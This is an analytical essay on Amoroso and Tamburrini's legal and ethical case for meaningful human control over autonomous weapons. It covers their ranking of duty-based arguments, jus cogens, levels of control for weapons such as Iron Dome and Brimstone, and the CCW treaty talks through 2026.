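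The rules avoid conflict between the kinds of argument by applying each kind to different cases. When a weapon would attack people, the prospect of fewer casualties cannot justify an exception.

Both rules mention only arguments against the weapons, but duties can also count in favour of a weapon. The duty of precaution may favour a machine that spares civilians, while the argument from dignity still rules it out. Both arguments are duty-based, so ranking duties above consequences does not resolve the conflict.

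Amoroso and Tamburrini illustrate the default rule with an example from a November 2016 report by Sebastian Brixey-Williams for British Pugwash, an organisation concerned with nuclear disarmament. He expected that unmanned craft on and under the water would probably make existing submarines much easier to find "within a decade". Submarines carrying nuclear missiles deter attack because they are hard to find. An enemy that destroyed every missile on land would still face retaliation from the sea. Underwater drones that could follow these submarines would remove that protection. The drones would have to be autonomous, since radio signals travel badly through salt water.

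An unarmed drone of this kind harms nobody directly, so for Amoroso and Tamburrini the duty-based arguments do not apply. The default rule does apply, and it supports prohibiting this use of the drones because they would undermine mutually assured destruction. The decade has now passed and Britain and the United States are still building missile submarines, so their governments evidently do not think the sea has become transparent, but the argument requires only that it could become so.

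A more awkward problem with the example is that the American definition requires an autonomous weapon to engage targets, and a drone that only follows a submarine engages none. A treaty using that definition would not cover the drone unless it were part of a larger system that attacks. A swarm that destroyed an unoccupied early-warning radar would be a better example, because it would plainly be a weapon and could make nuclear war more likely without killing anyone itself.

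### Are the basic duties peremptory norms?

Amoroso and Tamburrini want the priority rule to hold as a matter of law, regardless of what philosophers think about duties and consequences. They therefore appeal to peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), which are rules of international law that states may not depart from and that prevail over ordinary rules. They argue that the priority rule follows if the basic principles of humanitarian law, human rights law and criminal law have this status. They call this "a relatively unproblematic assumption". In a footnote, they explain that they cannot demonstrate it there, and refer to two early reports by Dire Tladi for the International Law Commission, the UN body of experts that helps to codify international law.

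The International Law Commission finished its work on the subject five years after the article appeared. Its *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)* (2022) confirms that such norms are "hierarchically superior" to other rules and sets a demanding test for identifying them. A very large and representative majority of states must accept not only that the rule is law but also that no departure from it is permitted.

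An annex lists eight examples: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture, together with the right of self-determination and "the basic rules of international humanitarian law". The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the International Law Commission did not apply its own test to these norms and only collected ones it had previously called peremptory. Tladi (2024), in *The UN ILC's Draft Conclusions on the Peremptory Norms of General International*, describes the list as a statement of fact about the Commission's earlier work and "not necessarily a normative claim". The list was still the main reason the General Assembly postponed a decision on the conclusions in 2022, with self-determination causing most of the difficulty. The UN General Assembly's *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus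 cogens)* (2023), a draft resolution from November 2023, only "takes note" of the conclusions and the annex. The list is expressly incomplete, so a norm's absence does not prove that it lacks peremptory status.

**The laws of war** do best under this check, since their basic rules are on the list. But the Commission did not say which rules are basic, and Tladi's fourth report, published by the United Nations in 2019, left that question open. An earlier study group of the Commission had interpreted "basic rules" as the prohibition of hostilities against civilians, which is the core of distinction. Proportionality and precaution are less certain to qualify in full. The article's conclusion also does not follow from the norm alone. A peremptory ban on attacking civilians would require a human to choose each target only if machines could not tell civilians from fighters well enough, and that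 is a prediction about technology, with no special legal rank.

**Individual criminal responsibility** is not on the list. The prohibition of crimes against humanity is, but prohibiting a crime is different from requiring that somebody answer for it. The International Law Commission expressly left aside what peremptory prohibitions imply for immunity and for the jurisdiction of national courts. The United Nations report cites some support from other courts. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the duty to investigate and punish those responsible for enforced disappearances is peremptory, and a Peruvian court took a similar view of crimes against humanity. Even if every court agreed, this would not quite be enough for Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument, because a duty to punish the guilty does not obviously forbid a state to use a weapon that may cause deaths for which nobody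 is guilty.

**Human dignity** is not on the list either. The nearest candidate is the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life, which the UN Human Rights Committee and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights both regard as peremptory. The United Nations report found strong support for such candidates but took no position on them. This right would support Asaro's version of the dignity argument, in which killing without human judgement is arbitrary. The African Commission partly supports him, saying in the same document that machines' selection of human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. But the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that in war the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary, and those laws do not explicitly require a human to decide.

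Writing alone in the same year as the joint article, Amoroso was more cautious about this. He treated the argument from dignity together with the "principles of humanity" in the Martens clause, an old provision that protects people in war where no specific rule does. He concluded that these principles are not a formal source of law and cannot support a prohibition by themselves, although they can strengthen other arguments. If the argument from dignity cannot support a legal prohibition by itself, it is hard to see how it could also be one that nothing may override.

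The list also includes the prohibition of aggression, which creates a different difficulty. If duties come first because of their peremptory status, the argument from peace can also rest on a peremptory norm, and the International Law Commission says that the order of its list implies no ranking. Amoroso and Tamburrini could rightly answer that only an act of aggression breaches this norm, and that buying weapons which make aggression more likely does not. But then an argument does not automatically gain peremptory status by invoking a peremptory prohibition, and this would apply to arguments from duty as well.

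The priority rule probably does not need such a strong premise. An ordinary binding rule already excludes exceptions for the greater good, unless the rule itself provides for them, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out before they turn to peremptory norms. Peremptory status mainly prevents states from agreeing to set the rule aside. Amoroso and Tamburrini can therefore do without the assumption for the laws of war, but for accountability and dignity they would still have to show that existing law contains a binding rule that autonomous weapons break.

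Some critics would reverse the ranking. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) finds that concerns about security at least show a need for regulation, whereas the duty-based arguments rest on "rather dubious premises". On this view, the confluence model gives priority to the weaker arguments.

### A lethal weapon under full human control

Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude by extending the ban to all destabilising autonomous weapons, lethal or not, "regardless of what level" of meaningful human control people exercise over them. The default rule, as worded, does not support a ban this broad. For example, a hypersonic swarm might be built to destroy crewed missile silos, with an officer who studies and approves every target. The swarm could wreck nuclear deterrence, so the wide argument supports banning it. But under the default rule, the wide argument applies only where duty-based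 arguments are "inapplicable", which Amoroso and Tamburrini explain as cases where the relevant duties and rights are not at stake. Here they are at stake, because the swarm would kill people, and the officer's control satisfies them. There is therefore no prohibition to enforce under the priority rule, and the default rule does not apply.

In his lecture that January, Tamburrini had worded the rule slightly differently, saying that we should turn to consequences when duties "provide no guidance". This wording helps if it means that duties give no further guidance once a weapon complies with them. But "permitted, provided that an officer approves each target" also seems to be guidance, so the earlier wording does not clearly solve the problem.

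A small change to the rule would bring the swarm under the ban. The rule could say that duties exclude some weapons and that consequences decide among all the rest, including lethal ones. Duties would keep their priority, because no good result could readmit a weapon they had excluded. But the proposal would no longer be limited to autonomous weapons. If an officer chooses every target, the swarm is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and the reason for banning it would apply equally to an ordinary missile that threatened the same silos.

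## How much human control: from the 2017 article to the authors' later rules

The duty-based arguments object to machines that decide by themselves to attack people. They do not settle how much a person has to do before the objection no longer applies. To answer that, Amoroso and Tamburrini use a scale of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person picks the targets and starts every attack.
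2. The software offers a choice of targets, and a person decides which of them to strike.
3. The software picks the targets but cannot attack until a person approves.
4. The software picks the targets and attacks unless a person vetoes this within a limited time.
5. The software picks the targets and attacks them, and no person is involved.

Amoroso and Tamburrini slightly changed Sharkey's level 4, adding that the time for a veto must be "still manageable". This excludes Iron Dome from that level, because they regard a veto that must be made within a split second as "utterly illusory".

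### The verdicts of 2017

The 2017 article applies the scale to the three kinds of weapon it had used to test the definition of autonomy.

**Sentry guns** such as the Super aEgis II may not operate at level 5, because the gun would then decide to shoot people. The priority rule permits any of the other four levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend level 3, since a sentry gun watching a fixed strip of land can wait for a person's approval without endangering friendly troops.

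Brimstone in its fire-and-forget mode, along with loitering drones such as the Harpy, needs level 4 control. Before each launch, an operator must judge which kinds of target the weapon may attack, and must be satisfied that its attacks will comply with distinction and proportionality in the area and period in which it will operate. After the launch, the operator must still be able to call off the attack if the situation changes. The 2017 article describes Brimstone in this mode as attacking without any further human intervention, so meeting level 4 seems to require a different missile, or at least a different mode.

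Iron Dome and similar defences may operate at level 5. Neither rule of the confluence model restricts them, because they attack rockets and Amoroso and Tamburrini do not expect them to be destabilising. Officers must still set the defended area in advance with the laws of war in mind. The article is stricter about active protection systems, which defend a vehicle against incoming fire and may have to work in crowded places. There they need at least as much human control as level 4 provides.

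Oddly, the sentry gets stricter control than a missile that might be used near civilians, even though the sentry works where there should be none. The reason seems to be that delaying the sentry's fire has little military downside. But if military convenience helps set the level of control, the verdicts do not follow from duties alone, and the priority rule was supposed to stop practical benefits from weakening duties.

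### Who answers for Iron Dome's mistakes?

A weapon aimed at rockets can still kill people. Patriot air-defence missiles, for example, have shot down friendly aircraft. Amoroso and Tamburrini use this example in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to illustrate automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. In their 2017 article, they write that if an Iron Dome-type system hits people, the officer who deployed it, the programmers and the manufacturers can be held responsible for their "culpable actions or omissions".

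This does not fit easily with the accountability argument. In the hospital example, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought it unfair to convict any of the four people at fault of a war crime. It is unclear why responsibility should be easier to assign when the machine is an interceptor. An officer who leaves the system running after learning that an airliner is about to cross the area is culpable, but so is one who knowingly sends an unreliable bomber over a hospital. If everyone was careful and the interceptor still hit the airliner, nobody did anything culpable, and the same accountability gap remains.

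They could reply that Iron Dome never decides to attack a person, so any deaths are accidents. That answers the argument from dignity, but the accountability argument was about deaths for which nobody can be held responsible, whether or not the machine was aiming at people. Their best defence is probably that such deaths will be rare when a system shoots only at rockets over an area that officers have chosen, and that a small enough accountability gap is tolerable. This is sensible, but a supporter of autonomous tank-hunting in an empty desert could make the same argument.

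### Three jobs for the human controller

In 2019 the authors turned from asking which weapons to ban to asking what human control is for. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, called meaningful human control "little more than an empty box", because states that liked the phrase did not agree on its content. They filled it by deriving one function of control from each duty-based argument. Their 2021 article in *Ethics & International Affairs* gives the functions these names:

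- The **fail-safe actor** stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. This role comes from the laws of war.
- The **accountability attractor** secures the legal conditions for holding someone criminally responsible if the weapon breaks the law.
- The **moral agency enactor** makes sure that a human takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. This role comes from dignity.

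Amoroso and Tamburrini require control to fulfil all three functions "jointly and invariably". "Invariably" is too strong for accountability because, as Crootof had objected, a weapon may cause a serious violation even when its operator is well informed and guilty of nothing.

The mention of property is also new. The 2017 article placed attacks on unoccupied infrastructure outside the duty-based arguments, but the later version of the dignity argument seems to cover at least some of them. It is hard to see why a machine bombing an empty warehouse would offend anyone's dignity, and Amoroso and Tamburrini do not explain why they extended the argument.

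A person can have the right level of control on the scale and still do none of these jobs. For example, the cursory human checks on targets proposed by Israel's Lavender system might formally count as level 2 or 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add conditions on the quality of control. Training should teach operators where the machine is likely to fail and how to resist automation bias. The weapon must also present its data in a form people can understand (interpretability) and give reasons for the attacks it proposes (explainability).

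These conditions could be more restrictive than the levels. The 2019 report observed that deep neural networks, the technology behind most modern image recognition, mostly could not meet them, and concluded that weapons that fail to meet them are incompatible with meaningful human control. Read strictly, this conclusion excludes much military AI even at level 2, where a human makes every choice.

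### The 2021 scheme

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject two simpler policies. The Dutch government had argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, an approach it called the "wider loop". This can work for a target known in advance, such as a mapped bunker, but not for targets the weapon finds along the way, because the plan may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. The opposite policy, no autonomy at all, would prohibit Iron Dome and its American and German counterparts, Phalanx and MANTIS, although nobody had seriously disputed that these systems were lawful.

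Their alternative is to require level 1 or 2 for every weapon by default. States may agree internationally on exceptions, and must write each one as a "bridge rule", an if-then statement that connects the general principles to a particular use. The "if" part covers three things:

- *What* the weapon does: whether it attacks or defends, whether its targets are known in advance, and whether there are people in them.
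- *Where* it operates, and especially whether civilians, friendly forces or hostile machines may be there.
- *How* it works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of level 1 or 2.

The "then" part states the level of control required.

The article gives one rule in full. If a weapon has an exclusively anti-materiel defensive function (it shoots only at objects, and only to protect something) and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a human must supervise it at level 4, with the power to override its choices. Suppose an army uses a rocket interceptor to protect a remote base, under airspace closed to civilian traffic. The interceptor meets both conditions, so level 4 is enough. If the army moves it next to a busy airport, it still shoots only at rockets, but the setting is less structured, so the exception may no longer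 apply. The default would then require a person to choose each rocket to intercept, and there is no time for that. The army would have to close the airspace, switch off the interceptor, or persuade other states to agree on a rule for airports.

The article suggests two exceptions at level 3. One is for targets that commanders chose during planning, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The other is for attacks on people, or on vehicles and buildings with people in them, in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Level 4 is not enough for these attacks because somebody has to check, before the weapon fires, whether the people are wounded or surrendering. The article's example is the Korean sentry gun.

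#### Is level 5 really excluded?

Level 5 is now incompatible with meaningful human control, though a weapon may select its own targets if the time and space are so limited that each choice can reliably be traced to a person. For example, an operator might fire several missiles at a particular line of tanks and let the missiles divide the tanks among them. Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, since the operator chose that line of tanks.

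Brimstone's search mode fails this test. The operator marks out a "kill box" and the missile finds its own targets inside it, so there is "a missing link" between the human's decision and the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini admit this is a borderline case. The 2017 article listed Brimstone among loitering munitions, but the 2021 article recognises that it cannot loiter, so an operator needs to be confident there are targets in the box before firing. This limitation should have counted in the missile's favour, yet the later verdict is stricter.

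They support it with Brimstone's history. An earlier version had only the autonomous mode, which was judged incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person pick the target by laser. This shows that a military user was uneasy about the autonomous mode, but it is weak evidence that the mode was unlawful, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law for political reasons.

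The change for Iron Dome is less substantial than it looks. In 2017 Amoroso and Tamburrini put it at level 5 because nobody had time to use the veto. By 2021 they had dropped the words "still manageable" from level 4 and put Iron Dome there, though the operator has no more time than before. In the 2021 article they also warn that supervising attacks at superhuman speed leaves "only the illusion of meaningful human control". They are more candid in a footnote to the 2019 report, where they accept that some defences have to act faster than people can follow. They suggest special rules for these, such as requiring a display that uses colours to show how closely an incoming object resembles a known projectile.

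Level 4 is still a useful safeguard, because an operator who cannot stop a particular interception may be able to shut down the system after its first mistake, before it makes more. But it does not give a human control over each decision to fire.

| | 2017 article | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | No default level | Level 1 or 2, unless states agree on an exception |
| Border sentry gun | Level 3 recommended, level 5 ruled out | Level 3 as an agreed exception, if no civilians are present |
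| Brimstone's search mode | Level 4 | Level 1 or 2; not a candidate for an exception |
| Iron Dome and similar defences | Level 5 allowed | Level 4 as an agreed exception |
| Level 5 in general | Allowed if the weapon neither targets people nor threatens stability | Excluded, unless each choice is traceable to a person |
| Peace and security | A separate ground for banning weapons | A closing remark |

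#### What happened to the argument from peace

In the 2017 article, the argument from peace and security could justify a ban by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini now call such considerations "comparatively less relevant" to deciding what human control should involve, and return to them only in the conclusion. There they observe that keeping humans involved limits the pace of fighting to what human reaction times allow, which makes opposing machines less likely to start a war by accident. They make an exception for some defensive systems.

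The new default applies to all weapons, so it covers a swarm that attacks only empty buildings. But it does not prohibit a weapon that threatens nuclear deterrence if an officer chooses every target. In their 2017 article, Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to ban such a weapon whatever the level of human control. The slower decisions that come with human control do not help much if the danger is that one side could destroy the other's missiles.

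### The Red Cross's proposal, and who grants the exceptions

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design. The rules would regulate all other autonomous weapons, partly by requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini equate these rules with level 1 or 2 on their own scale for attacks on people and level 4 for attacks on objects.

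Amoroso and Tamburrini see the main difference between their proposal and the ICRC's in how each treats a weapon that nobody has thought of. The ICRC would permit it within limits if it fell outside the two prohibitions, while they would require level 1 or 2 until states agreed otherwise. Their default is safer if new weapons tend to appear faster than new treaties. However, they would accept level 3 for sentry guns, which is more permissive than the ICRC's position as they interpret it. This difference may not matter much in practice, since a gun that waits for human approval is not an autonomous weapon under the usual definition and the ICRC's prohibition might not apply to it.

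A strict default also gives a lot of power to whoever can block an exception. The authors want states to grant exceptions by consensus, and hope that this prospect will reassure governments that rely on missile defence. But Israel's adversaries would have little reason to agree to an exception for Iron Dome. A government in that position would be unwise to join until the treaty itself contained the exceptions it needed, so the hardest bargaining would probably come at the start.

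A treaty would also need a way to check compliance, because the same gun can operate at level 3 one day and level 5 the next. The 2019 report takes up a suggestion by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann that states keep records of each engagement and show them to a treaty organisation when there is evidence of a violation. Switzerland had suggested, less ambitiously, that each state review its own weapons for compliance with existing law. Amoroso and Tamburrini think such reviews could use their framework, and they approve of much in the American directive's separate rules for different uses. But senior American officials can waive those rules, and other states can write different ones.

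Other researchers have since cited the three roles and the differentiated approach as one of several attempts to make meaningful human control workable. These citations do not show that the scheme shaped the diplomacy, where the idea that control should vary with context was already common. In 2018, for example, the United States told the Geneva talks that there was no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment".

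### The Geneva talks in 2026

In 2023 the CCW states asked their experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, 2025). A December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft required such control without clearly prohibiting weapons that lack it, and that the drafters had removed a requirement for the weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

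The July 2026 draft restored requirements of that kind, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 36 of that draft required "human judgement and control" and set out practical measures in four subparagraphs. The ICRC thought the text good enough to start negotiations, but noted that it did not prohibit weapons that target people and that the drafters had removed a rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can also be a lawful target, but the soldiers may have left it by the time the weapon arrives.

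The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, as their chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Before the adoption that day, according to the UN's automatic transcript, the chair explained how to read the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the system decides which ones to attack, it counts as an autonomous weapon. This distinction is very close to the one Amoroso and Tamburrini drew between a chosen column of tanks and Brimstone's kill box, although nothing suggests that the chair took it from them.

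At the same session, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control". It also understood paragraph 36 to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. Depending on how broad those parameters are, that could include much of what the 2021 article excludes as level 5. Despite the agreement on wording, there was therefore a large disagreement about how much control it requires.

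States still had to decide what to do with the text. By August, more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that in October a group of seven countries proposed completing a draft protocol in 2027, and that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, suggested 2028 instead.

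In the early hours of 21 November, states at the Review Conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Reuters, 2026) reports that around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and that the agreement left the legal force of any future measures undecided.

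The consensus rule still applies, so any of the 128 parties can block the result. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a separate process. Amoroso and Tamburrini raised the same possibility in 2019, citing the treaty on anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the CCW. A treaty negotiated that way could avoid the veto, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.
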